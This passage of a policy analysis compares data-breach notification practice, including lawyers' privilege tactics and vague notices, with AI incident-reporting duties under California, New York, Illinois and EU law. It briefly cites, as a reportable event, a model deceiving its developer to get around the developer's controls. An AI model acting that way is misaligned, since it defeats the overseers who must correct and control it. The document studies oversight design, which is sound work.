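A regulator can learn things that never appear in the letter. According to Kesari, a company in Alabama has to give the attorney general a synopsis of the breach, the approximate number of residents affected, details of any free services it is offering, and the name and phone number of an employee who can answer questions. The company may add information later, and anything it marks as confidential stays out of public records. The named employee may be more useful than the synopsis, since an investigator can call and ask about whatever the company left out.

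Health-care organizations must also report breaches to the federal health department, which publishes a list of those affecting 500 or more people. Each entry gives the number of people affected, the general type of breach and where the data was kept, such as on a laptop or in email. For many closed cases, the department adds a short account of what it found and how the organization responded.

An attorney general can ask a court to order a company to protect its customers, and can seek compensation or penalties. In 2018, Uber agreed to pay $148 million to settle a joint investigation by several states, after keeping a 2016 breach quiet for about a year. The case shows that hiding a breach can be expensive, but not that sending a vague notice can be.

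Most filings probably don't lead to an investigation. Kesari cites figures showing that California's attorney general had about $5 million and 23 lawyers for all consumer protection work, and attorneys general tend to concentrate on high-profile breaches. Kesari can't tell why notifying a regulator reduces identity theft. Companies may fear an investigation, or officials may be better at reaching the people affected.

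The cause of a large breach can also come out without a regulator. The journalist Brian Krebs revealed the Home Depot breach on September 2, 2014, before the company announced it. According to Hydari and colleagues, Home Depot later disclosed that the hackers had entered its network with a vendor's stolen login and then put card-stealing malware on its store registers. But Home Depot faced questions from reporters and shareholders, which a small clinic or a local employer usually doesn't.

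Even when breach notices are poor, public registers let outsiders find out how poor they are and press for better ones, a benefit that the registers' designers may not have intended. Because states publish the notices, researchers know that they have become vaguer. If the documents had been kept private, Zou and colleagues couldn't have graded the Maryland letters, and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse couldn't have compared PowerSchool's filings with press reports.

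### Which of these effects AI reports could have

AI incident reports go to officials in confidence, which removes much of what may have made breach laws work. Customers and investors won't normally hear that a developer has filed one, so the developer has less reason to fear embarrassment. Filing is also cheap, because the developer doesn't have to write to thousands of people, staff a call center or pay for credit monitoring. The people affected get no letter that would prompt them to protect themselves. Outsiders will have to rely on official summaries to count incidents, and if those summaries are anonymous, they won't be able to compare developers.

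Fung and colleagues describe an older style of regulation in which companies sent information to the government for experts to use. Most of it, they write, made "a one-way trip" to Washington or the state capitals and stayed there in scattered files. They see some value in this, since officials used the information to set and enforce standards, but this kind of reporting can't produce the cycle that cleaned up restaurants in Los Angeles.

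One failed disclosure policy looks more like AI incident reporting than restaurant grading does. Several states made hospitals disclose medical errors, hoping that patients would choose safer hospitals, but Fung and colleagues conclude that these laws hadn't worked by 2004. Telling an error from an unpreventable bad outcome can take a long investigation and expert judgment. Few people are present when an error happens, and the patient may never know about it. An AI developer may have the same trouble deciding whether its model caused some harm, and the person harmed may not know that a model was involved.

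Some of the changes the Berkeley interviewees described could happen inside an AI company without any publicity. A developer that has to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it needs people who can investigate quickly, and those people can cite the requirement when they argue for better logs and monitoring. The security officers had a stronger argument, though, because their employers feared news coverage.

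Follow-up by regulators is the mechanism most likely to carry over to AI incident reports, since it doesn't depend on the public reading anything. Kesari's 9.6% is encouraging, but it comes from states where companies had to notify the public as well as the attorney general. It therefore measures what a regulator adds to public disclosure, not how well a regulator would do alone. California's AI reports also go first to an office that coordinates emergency responses, whereas an attorney general is a law enforcement official who can sue companies.

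## Why breach notices leave out the cause

Most companies gave the cause in their breach notices in 2020, but few do now. Whether AI incident reports will be equally uninformative depends on why that changed. If companies leave out the cause only because no statute requires it, an AI regulator can fix the problem by asking for the cause on its reporting form. But if they leave it out because they expect lawsuits, asking for it will mostly lead AI developers to word their answers more carefully.

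Breach notices may leave out the cause because most state laws don't require it, lawyers advise clients to withhold it, some companies don't know it when they write the notice, and law firms produce many of the letters in bulk. These reasons could all be true at once, but each calls for a different remedy.

### What state laws require

According to Pillsbury's *California Data Breach Notification Requirements*, California's breach statute is unusual because it contains a model form. But a company can fill in the form's "What Happened?" section without giving the cause.

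New York requires more detail about the stolen data. *Data Breach Notices Lack Key Details*, from Consumers' Checkbook, quotes the state's rule that a company must specify which elements of personal information an intruder accessed. Customers then learn which data the intruder has, but not how the intruder got it.

Massachusetts forbids companies to tell residents how a data breach happened. The state legislature's *Duty to report known security breach or unauthorized use of personal information*, as it stood in June 2026, requires letters to residents to cover police reports and free credit freezes but forbids them to include "the nature of the breach" or the number of residents affected. The company must give both facts to the attorney general and the state's consumer affairs director. It must also tell them who was responsible, if it knows, whether it has a written security program, and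 what it has done since the breach.

A company in Massachusetts must therefore report to officials in writing what it may not tell its customers. Customers can request the official version as a public record, and the statute requires the consumer affairs office to explain how, but probably few do. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.349*, an earlier proposal, would have replaced the paragraph containing the ban with one that had no such ban. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse regrets that Massachusetts doesn't supply the letters behind its summary tables, but those letters couldn't lawfully describe the breach.

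Companies can legally leave the cause out of a breach notice under most state laws, but that can't explain why they stopped including it. Most state laws didn't require a cause in 2018 either, and 93% of the Maryland letters from that year gave one.

A proper test would compare a state that requires disclosure of the cause with one that doesn't. The available data allow only a rough version, using Washington, where the Attorney General's Office sorts the breach notifications it receives by cause. FOX 13 Seattle's *WA data breaches have reached all-time high, AG report finds* reports that 78% of breaches reported in the year to July 2024 were cyberattacks and more than half of those were ransomware, so the office identified ransomware in at least 39% of all reported breaches. In the 2025 letters that the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse could read, which came from several states, ransomware was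 mentioned in 111 of 1,647 cases, or about 7%.

The gap suggests that officials learn things customers don't, but it could have other causes. The years differ, and Washington's staff may have used news reports or phone calls. Many companies also write about "encryption" or "network disruption" instead of ransomware, and an experienced official would recognize what they meant. Even a filing that names ransomware doesn't reveal how the intruder got in. The official notices in Massachusetts would be a better test because the law requires them to state the nature of the breach, but nobody seems to have collected them and compared them with letters from elsewhere.

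### How lawyers keep the findings out of writing

James Lee, the president of the Identity Theft Resource Center, blames lawyers for breach notices that leave out the cause. In IT Brew's *ITRC breach report reveals lack of detailed breach reporting*, he says that federal courts have stopped people from suing over a breach unless it harmed them. He says lawyers therefore tell companies to leave out anything the law doesn't require, to avoid creating a "roadmap for discovery". Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence to the other.

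The best evidence on what these lawyers do comes from *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023). Between 2020 and 2022, the researchers conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators (the technicians who work out what an intruder did), insurers and others. They took notes because recording made people uncomfortable. They acknowledge that such interviews can't establish how common a practice is, but the lawyers and investigators largely agreed about how the process works.

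The process is designed to secure legal privilege, which lets a company withhold from opponents in court its communications with its lawyers and some work done for them. Privilege can cover an outside expert who is helping the lawyer give legal advice. A related protection covers documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. Neither is meant to cover work that the company would have commissioned anyway for business reasons. This is a problem for breach investigations, because any company would want to know how a thief got into its network.

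Lawyers try to get around this difficulty in several steps:

1. The company calls a lawyer before it calls a technician. Insurers encourage this. One investigator said that many of the emergency numbers on cyber insurance policies connect directly to a law firm.
2. The lawyer hires the forensic firm, usually through a contract among the lawyer, the company and the investigators. The contract describes the work as support for legal advice. Some lawyers prefer investigators who have never worked for the company, since a judge might treat an existing supplier's work as ordinary business. The new team then has to learn the network in the middle of an emergency.
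3. The lawyer controls who hears the findings. Some lawyers insist on being copied on every email, and most limit important discussions to a small group of managers. Employees who know the systems best may have to leave a call as soon as they have answered the investigators' questions.
4. The investigators write down as little as possible. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged a final written report, and about half told investigators as a matter of routine not to produce one. One investigator said lawyers requested a formal report in under 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".
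5. The lawyer avoids giving documents to insurers, regulators or the police, because sharing them might forfeit the privilege. Courts disagree about whether a company that shows a document to a regulator can still withhold it from people who sue.

When investigators do write a report, the lawyers help edit it. One lawyer's guidelines were "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want the report to describe a particular server as vulnerable.

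Many of the lawyers traced their caution to a court ruling against Capital One, a bank from which an intruder stole the personal data of about 100 million customers in 2019. The day after discovering the theft, Capital One hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they engaged the security company Mandiant to investigate at Debevoise's direction. Mandiant's report contained a timeline, an analysis of the failed defenses, and a list of repairs. Debevoise received it first, then passed it to the bank's legal department, board and some technical staff.

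Capital One's customers sued after its data breach and asked for Mandiant's report on it. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand the report over, because it had failed to show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different one if no lawsuit had been expected. The bank also had a contract with Mandiant before the breach and had shared the report with employees who weren't lawyers. Capital One had followed the standard practice at the time, so other companies could no longer count on that practice to keep their reports from plaintiffs.

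Lawyers responded to the ruling by commissioning fewer written reports. One told Schwarcz and colleagues that about 75% of investigations had produced a written report before the ruling, and that at most 25% did now. Another had received no reports since. A third would commission a full report only if the intruder had taken no personal information that the company needed to disclose. If many lawyers follow that policy, the best-documented incidents will be ones for which nobody gets a breach notice.

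Schwarcz and colleagues studied investigators' reports, so applying their findings to customer letters requires a fairly small inference. A company that has gone to such trouble to keep the cause out of a confidential report has little reason to put it in a letter that the attorney general will post online.

Lee said in Digital Transactions' *Data Breaches in 2022 Hit a Near Record High* that companies now withhold facts that could help people prove actual harm, which court rulings require before they can sue. That makes sense for evidence of harm, such as a criminal gang's publication of the stolen files. But the attack vector is mostly relevant to whether the company was careless, and a harm requirement should give companies less to fear from lawsuits and let them be more open. The Capital One ruling seems a better explanation for missing causes, since it exposed the documents in which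 investigators describe a company's mistakes.

### Whether the company knows the cause in time

Some companies may leave out the cause because they haven't found it. In its report on 2022, the Identity Theft Resource Center suggested that more attacks and tighter budgets were slowing investigations. It cited an IBM figure of 207 days for the median time to identify a breach, but that period ends when the company discovers the breach, before any notice is due. Companies often have ample time to investigate between discovering a breach and sending notices.

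Prosper Marketplace, a lending company, discovered an intruder on September 1, 2025 and filed its notice that December, according to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. Conduent, which handles paperwork for companies and government agencies, discovered its breach in January 2025, and the Clearinghouse dates Conduent's reports from October to December. Across all California notices from 2020 to 2025, the median gap between breach and notice was 136 days. That figure includes the time before discovery, but it is little evidence that a deadline forced companies to write before they were ready.

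Investigators can't always find the cause of a breach, and an early guess may be wrong. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues about a chief executive who was sure the intruder had come in through the IT director's computer. Timestamps later showed that the breach had begun before that computer was compromised. If the company had explained the breach in the first few days, it would probably have named the wrong cause.

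Legal caution can also prevent a company from learning the cause of a breach. Investigators complained that they had to route questions through lawyers while the evidence was disappearing. One said that some of it might no longer exist "by the time you finish monkeying around with the lawyer". A company may therefore be telling the truth when it writes that it doesn't know the cause, even though its own lawyers made it harder to find.

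A school or clinic whose records were on a supplier's server can't inspect that server, so it depends on what the supplier tells it. Eight of the twenty largest breaches reported in 2025 happened at service providers, by the Clearinghouse's count. Massachusetts requires a supplier to tell its client the date and nature of a breach, but lets it withhold trade secrets and confidential business information.

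Short deadlines don't explain the decline since 2020 in the share of notices that give an attack vector, because California's 30-day limit applied only from January 2026. They may now be adding slightly to the decline. By the Identity Theft Resource Center's count, the share fell by about six percentage points in the first half of 2026, but it had already fallen by about five points the year before the limit applied, so any extra effect is small so far.

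If companies left out the cause mainly because they didn't know it yet, later notices should name it more often. California's statute doesn't require a second letter when a company learns what happened. Massachusetts requires further notice to update or correct the required information. Notices to officials must include the nature of the breach, but letters to residents can't, however late the company sends them.

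Companies do send updates when they have more people to notify. Conduent filed supplementary notices as it identified more of the people affected. Change Healthcare was still sending notices twenty months after its 2024 ransomware attack, and its last notice of 2025 was 21 pages long, with a spreadsheet of the organizations whose patients' data it had held. But the Identity Theft Resource Center's count of 2024 notices that gave no cause barely changed in a year. Some of the companies that sent them must have learned the cause in that time, but they had no duty to report it.

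### Letters from a production line

Much of this work goes to law firms that handle breaches in bulk. Schwarcz and colleagues report that people in the business call them "breach mills". These firms join insurers' lists of approved lawyers, accept lower fees in return for a steady supply of cases, and give most of the work to junior staff. One firm may handle thousands of incidents a year. Some lawyers charged $300 to $500 an hour, while partners at elite firms charged around $1,500.

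Lawyers at the more expensive firms described the work as "cookie cutter" and "formulaic". They compete with the breach mills, so they aren't impartial, but the wording of the letters partly supports them. The phrase "suspicious activity" appears in most of the Clearinghouse's 2025 cases, and 45% involved a letter that described "unauthorized access" without explaining how the intruder got in. Thousands of organizations wouldn't have settled on the same few phrases independently.

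Bulk drafting explains why breach letters look alike, but it is a weaker explanation for why they leave out the cause. A template can include a blank for the cause as easily as a stock phrase that avoids it. Schwarcz and colleagues cite one industry count showing that lawyers were already coordinating more than 4,000 incident responses in 2018. The Maryland letters from that year also shared a format, but most of them gave a cause.

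Templates could, however, spread a change quickly. If a firm with a thousand clients deletes a sentence from its template, the notices of a thousand organizations become less informative without any of them choosing the change. Mailing companies may also contribute, but the study has little information on who writes and prints the letters.

Nobody has much opportunity to send a poor letter back for revision, either. The Massachusetts Legislature requires the consumer affairs office to post a company's sample letter within one business day of receiving it. The office has more time to verify the facts in its own summary of breaches, and must add new findings as they emerge, but by then the letter has already gone out. A law firm that never hears a complaint about its standard wording has no reason to change it.

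### Which explanation fits the years after 2020

The Identity Theft Resource Center dates the decline to the last quarter of 2021, but its own quarterly figures suggest it started earlier. In 2020, 18% of cyberattack notices had no specified attack method. The center's breakdown for 2021 implies about 30% in the first quarter, 33% in the second, 32% in the third and 38% in the fourth. These percentages again count every "Other" notice as unexplained.

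The rise therefore began within months of the Capital One ruling in mid-2020. State rules on what notices must contain didn't change much in those months, and California's deadline was still years away. In July 2021 another court ruled similarly on an investigator's report in a case against Rutter's. Lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that the two cases had made them less confident in privilege.

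Timing alone is weak evidence that Capital One was the main reason notices became vaguer, and two facts count against it. Federal courts in Oregon and Virginia had already refused to protect breach reports in 2017 and 2019, and letters remained fairly informative afterwards. Notices also kept getting vaguer through 2026, long after a single ruling should have had its effect. Both facts would make sense if Capital One mattered because it was famous, and the new habits then spread gradually through insurers' lists and shared templates. This is a guess, but it matches what lawyers said about changing their practice.

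The number of lawsuits is less informative. Morrison Foerster's *Privacy Litigation 2022 Year in Review* counted 20 settlements in federal data breach cases in 2022, up from 16 in 2021. Settlements usually come well after the breach, and there are too few of them to explain a change across thousands of notices.

Victim counts are better evidence of why companies leave out the cause, because notices began to include counts more often while stating causes less often. A company short of time would struggle to provide either, since working out whose details were in stolen files can take months. A company worried about lawsuits has more reason to leave out the cause than the count, because the count doesn't suggest that anyone was careless. Some states also require the count. This pattern fits weak rules about what notices must contain, combined with fear of lawsuits, and it doesn't fit ignorance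 of the cause very well.

The center has become more certain of the reason. In January 2023 it wrote that more research was needed to find the main reason, and called its evidence anecdotal. Lee gave several explanations then, including that companies disclosed only the legal minimum for non-legal reasons and that state laws were written when most breaches involved lost laptops or paper. In the interview with IT Brew, Lee said it was "nothing more complicated than" the court rulings and the advice that followed. In its report on 2025, the center also blames differences among state laws and in how states carry them out, according to SC Media's *Transparency lacking amid record high data breach incidence*.

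Companies most likely began leaving out the cause because state laws allowed it, litigation gave them a reason to, and law firms spread the practice through standard letters. Not knowing the cause probably explains a minority of the omissions. There is good evidence of how lawyers behave, but only indirect evidence that litigation is why the letters changed.

### What would restore the cause in an AI report

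Each explanation implies a different remedy, and a different pattern in AI incident reports if nobody applies it.

| Why the cause is missing | Remedy | What AI reports would look like without it |
|---|---|---|
| The law doesn't require it | A form with specific questions about the cause | Complete answers to the questions on the form, and silence on everything else |
| The company fears lawsuits | Protection from having the report used in court | Vague answers even to specific questions |
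| The company doesn't know yet | Compulsory updates | An honest "under investigation" that nobody ever replaces |
| Lawyers draft in bulk and nobody objects | An official who reads reports and sends back poor ones | The same few phrases from different developers |

A better reporting form is the easiest remedy, and there is some reason to expect it to work, since companies generally complete the items that a breach statute lists. It would work much less well if companies omit the cause mainly because they fear lawsuits, because an AI developer could answer a question about root cause with a broad category and still meet the form's requirements.

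Protection from liability makes candor safer but doesn't ensure it, and it could let a careless company hide evidence from people it harmed. Schwarcz and colleagues therefore propose keeping material from an investigation confidential whether or not a lawyer commissioned it, so that companies could investigate properly and keep written records. In return, companies would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis, which injured customers could still use. Even then, habits might be slow to change, because breach lawyers sell confidentiality as part of their service.

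Compulsory updates would help only if they covered the cause. When Conduent and Change Healthcare updated their notices, they wrote at length about who was affected, so a rule that only required "further information" from AI developers might produce longer lists of affected users without explaining the cause.

Templates may be less of a problem for AI reports, at least at first. There are few frontier developers, and an official who receives a handful of reports a year has time to read each one and ask about it. The answers would also help show why a developer left out the cause. A developer that supplies the cause the next day already knew it, and probably left it out because the form didn't ask or because nobody had previously objected. A developer that replies through outside counsel and adds little is more likely worried about a lawsuit.

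## What AI laws require a report to say, and who may read it

California, New York and Illinois require a developer to report the date of an AI incident, the reasons it counts as a critical safety incident, and a brief description. They don't require the developer to explain why it happened. A voluntary European code requires much more, including a root cause analysis and regular updates. The forecast that AI reports will be as uninformative as breach notices partly assumes that AI laws let developers write as little. That is largely true of the American laws as they stand, but false of the European code.

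MS Law Group writes in *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* that anyone who knows data-breach laws will recognize the structure of the Illinois act, with its short deadline, required content and faster timetable for emergencies. Some breach laws, however, require more facts than the Illinois act does.

### The four items in the state laws

SB 53 tells Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, to set up a way of reporting critical safety incidents. The California Legislature listed four items that it must include:

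1. the date of the incident
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
3. "a short and plain statement" describing it
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model, meaning use inside the company.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting section of the RAISE Act, lists the same four items. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* (SB 315) also puts all four on the state's form, but a separate sentence on what the developer's report "shall include" leaves out internal use. A developer in Illinois could therefore argue that it doesn't have to answer that part of the form. Losing that answer would matter to officials because an incident inside a company has few outside witnesses.

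A developer's reasons why an incident qualifies may be more informative than its description of the incident. Most reportable events involve death, injury or enormous damage, and for those a developer can give its reason in a few words, such as "the model caused an injury." But the laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. To explain why such an event qualifies, a developer would have to describe the deception, rule out such a test and give some account of the danger.

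The list omits many basic facts. A developer doesn't have to name the model, give the number of people hurt or the cause, describe any repair, or state whether the danger has passed. It also doesn't have to say when it discovered the incident, although California's deadline runs from that date. An official in Sacramento who receives a report three months after an incident could therefore, like Sunrise's customers, be unable to tell whether the report was late.

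A company that loses customer records in Massachusetts must tell officials more than California's list requires from a frontier developer whose model has contributed to fifty deaths. The additional information includes the number of residents affected and what the company has done since the breach.

A short first report is a problem, however, only if no fuller report follows it. Its main purpose is to alert the authorities, and engineers shouldn't have to spend the first day of an emergency on paperwork. When someone faces imminent death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours, but they don't prescribe what the alert must say.

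### Deadlines and later reports

The three states differ more on timing and enforcement than on content.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline runs from | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or having facts to support a reasonable belief that it did | Having facts to support a reasonable belief that it occurred |
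| Later reports | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Recipient | Cal OES | An office in the state's financial regulator | A state agency and the attorney general |
| First yearly summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

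SB 53 doesn't define discovery, so a developer could spend weeks deciding whether a strange event met the legal definition of an incident and then count the 15 days from that decision. Illinois mostly prevents this delay because its 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York uses the same test but also allows 72 hours from a determination that an incident has occurred, and it doesn't specify which date controls if they differ.

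A three-day deadline gets the news to officials sooner, but few developers will know the cause by then. The rule on later reports therefore matters more in New York and Illinois than in California. In all three states, a developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report", so one that first writes "under investigation" does not have to update it. In the breach record, companies that did not have to send an update naming the cause almost never sent one.

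The developer may not have to investigate. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws require reports but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep. Unless another law or an expected lawsuit required it to keep its activity logs, a developer could delete them on its usual schedule before anyone requested them. If an official asked about the cause six months later, it might no longer be possible to establish.

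New York can fix much of this without passing another law. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) says the new office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, and its examples include "post-critical safety incident information". A rule requiring a second report within 60 days, with the cause and the repair, would fit that description. California is less flexible because SB 53 doesn't give the agency that oversees it broad power to make rules, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*.

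Cal OES could add questions to its form, because SB 53 lists what the form must include and doesn't forbid anything else. But the law doesn't clearly oblige developers to answer them. Developers might answer anyway, since companies writing breach notices tend to fill in every heading they are given.

### Whether one sentence would be enough

Suppose a developer sent California this invented report: "On March 3, during internal use, we lost control of a frontier model and a contractor was injured, so the event is a critical safety incident." The sentence gives the date, describes the event, explains why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and states that it involved internal use. On a literal reading, it would meet California's and New York's requirements, and it contains more than the Illinois list requires.

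It would be a poor report for almost any reader. An official would learn that something serious had happened and would know to call the company, but wouldn't learn what the model did, how it hurt anyone, whether it was still running, or whether other companies' models might do the same.

A regulator could object to such a report by pointing to the phrase "short and plain statement," which comes from the federal rule on what a plaintiff must write to start a lawsuit. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has read that rule to require enough facts to make the claim plausible, so a plaintiff can't merely assert that the defendant broke the law. By analogy, "we lost control of a frontier model" might name the incident without describing it. Courts might not read AI laws the same way, and even if they did, the report would need more facts about the event but not necessarily its cause.

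All three states also prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A developer might break this rule if it blamed a malicious user when it knew its own safeguards had failed, but probably not if it left out the cause, especially since California and Illinois exempt statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

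A large developer's own promises could require it to do more. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, which in California and New York must cover how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A developer that breaks its framework faces the same maximum fine as one that fails to report. A developer whose framework promised to find the root cause of each incident and send the findings to the state would therefore have to do both. But the developer writes the framework, so it has a reason to keep the commitment vague.

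### What the European rules require

The EU AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk AI systems and for the most capable general models.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid. The provider must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can meet the deadline with an incomplete report but must then send a complete one. American developers don't have to send a second report.

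Article 73 also addresses LaRoche's complaint about the state laws. The provider must investigate without delay, and the investigation must include a risk assessment and corrective action. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities.

The article doesn't list what a complete report has to contain. The European Commission is supposed to issue guidance on this, and in September 2025 it published a draft and a reporting template. The 2026 regulation amending the AI Act postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those rules apply, few if any providers will have a high-risk system to report on.

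Frontier developers have a different duty, which is already in force. The AI Act classes the most capable general models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Their providers must report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". "Relevant information" is so loose that a developer could comply by reporting very little.

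The detail is in Commitment 9 of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. A developer that signs agrees to report:

- when the incident started and ended, what harm it did, and to whom
- the chain of events that led to it
- which model was involved, and what material shows the model's involvement
- what the developer has done or intends to do in response
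- a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or that somebody got around
- related patterns from the developer's monitoring, such as near misses.

The developer must send its first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep its records of the incident for at least five years.

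The table below compares these requirements with the five questions a useful report should answer. It covers only what a developer must include, and a developer could choose to report more under any of the laws.

| Question | The three US states | EU Article 73 | EU code, Commitment 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Partly: the incident date and a short statement | Yes, but the article has no list of facts | Yes: dates, chain of events and the model involved |
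| Why did it happen? | No | Partly: the provider must investigate | Yes: root cause analysis |
| How much harm did it do? | Only enough to show that the event qualifies | Partly: the deadline depends on the type of harm | Yes: the harm and who suffered it |
| What has the company changed? | No | Partly: the provider must take corrective action | Yes: what it has done or plans to do |
| Could it happen again? | No | Partly: the provider must assess the risk | Partly: near misses and other patterns at the same developer |

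A one-sentence report wouldn't satisfy the code, and neither would a stock phrase like "unexpected model behavior", which doesn't identify the inputs, the outputs or the failed safeguard. The main advantage of splitting the cause into parts is that it rules out such answers. If the report had a single box marked "root cause", a developer could enter just a category, as many companies do with "unauthorized access" in breach notices.

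The code has weaknesses too. The deadline for the final report runs from when the incident is resolved, so a developer that considers an incident unresolved can keep sending updates instead of a final report. The code is also voluntary. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article from a legal research organization, explains that neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines bind companies or courts, though together they are the most authoritative reading of the Act until a court rules. OpenAI has signed the code, but Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't. A developer that doesn't sign still has to report "relevant information", but it can dispute what counts as relevant.

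If an incident met both definitions, a developer that had signed the code would have to send the EU's AI Office a root cause analysis but send Cal OES only four items. The AI Office could therefore learn far more than Cal OES about an accident in San Francisco, and SB 53 does not entitle Cal OES to a copy of the European report.

### Who may read a report

The public has no right to read the state reports, because California, New York and Illinois all exempt them from their public records laws. The office that holds a report can refuse a journalist's or researcher's request for it. Outsiders may hear nothing about a California report until the state publishes its first summary, unless the developer or an official discloses it.

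That summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's calendar of agency reports. It will be anonymous, and the office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Anonymity is hard to preserve when there are so few frontier developers. If Cal OES reviewed only one incident in a year, almost any concrete detail could identify the company, so the office might publish little more than a number. New York and Illinois also let their offices include in their summaries anything they consider relevant to the safety of frontier models, as well as recommendations for changing the law. Those offices could describe a weakness that several companies share without describing any particular incident.

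Other developers would benefit most from knowing an incident's cause, but they receive nothing directly. California and Illinois can pass reports to their own legislatures, governors and state agencies, and to the federal government. New York's office can send them at its discretion to "other governmental entities", a phrase that seems to include other states. No state has a procedure for warning competitors whose models might have the same fault. A state could presumably issue a general warning, but it would first have to know the cause.

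If states shared reports, officials could at least see whether similar incidents were happening in different places. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing them securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help most if the states received different information, but under the current laws a developer could send all three the same short statement.

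California might not receive some reports. Each of the three states can designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, which developers can then follow instead of the state's rules. New York would still get copies at the same time as the federal authorities. California's SB 53 doesn't require copies, and the federal rules that California designates don't have to include any reporting to the state. If the federal reports were more detailed than California's, the country would have more information overall, even though California would have less.

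### Whether secrecy would make reports franker

Defenders of these laws can answer that confidential reports will be more candid. Companies write breach letters knowing that customers, reporters and plaintiffs' lawyers will read them. An AI developer that writes to one office has less to fear from bad publicity, and it doesn't reveal its methods to competitors or its unfixed flaws to hackers.

The California Legislature gave a narrower reason for the secrecy. It was concerned that publishing a report could endanger people or hamper the response to the incident. That concern is reasonable if, for example, a model had helped someone make a weapon, but a report limited to the four required items would seldom contain anything so dangerous. The exemption makes more sense if developers volunteer much more than the statute requires, as the legislature may have expected.

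Breach law offers some evidence that officials learn more than the public, since Washington's attorney general identified ransomware far more often than letters to customers mentioned it. But this doesn't show that officials learned more because their reports were kept secret. In Massachusetts, officials get more facts than customers because the statute requires it, and the public can request the filings.

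The candor argument is weakest on lawsuits, which are probably the main reason that breach notices leave out the cause. A public records exemption lets a government office withhold a report from the public, but a court could still order the developer to give its copy to someone who sues over an injury caused by a model. None of the three reporting sections protects a report from use in court, and SB 53 expressly leaves other legal rights and remedies in place.

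New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits for violations of the AI laws themselves. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) also protects large developers by stating that nothing in the article prevents them from arguing that somebody or something else caused the harm. But neither provision stops an injured person from suing over the injury. A developer's lawyer would notice that the report has to explain why the event was a critical safety incident, which can mean admitting in writing that the company lost control of its model and that somebody got hurt.

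Schwarcz and colleagues found that breach lawyers avoid giving investigators' findings to regulators, because sharing a document may forfeit the company's legal privilege. An AI developer's lawyers would have the same concern, even if few officials could read the report. They may worry more about European reports, because if the company were sued in the United States, an American court might order it to produce a root cause analysis it had sent to Brussels. The code's specific questions would probably still yield more information than a request for a short statement, but the lawyers are likely to edit the answers heavily.

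So secrecy probably makes developers somewhat more willing to describe what happened, and much less willing to admit fault. It also prevents outside researchers from checking the reports, a problem that breach law avoided. If AI reports are poor, only a few officials will know, and they may not want to publicize it.

California gives those officials some ways to check a developer's account. Members of the public can also report incidents, although Cal OES only has to review developers' reports. SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a serious danger or a violation of the act. An engineer who knew that a report left out the cause could therefore tell the state, if the omission broke the law or the danger was serious enough. Illinois has similar protections. New York's act has none, according to Morrison Foerster's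 *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor access to unredacted material, and publish the findings with redactions. The audit covers the act's section on safety frameworks and other public disclosures, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor might examine how a developer handles incidents, if its framework covers that, but wouldn't necessarily assess the incident reports.

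### What officials can do about a thin report

A short report can still be useful if the official who receives it can get answers to follow-up questions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats what happens after a report arrives as a separate design choice, alongside others such as who receives it and whether reporters can stay anonymous. The state laws barely address what happens after a report arrives. Cal OES "shall review" each developer's report, and the offices in New York and Illinois must do the same, but none of the three reporting sections explicitly authorizes officials to demand more information.

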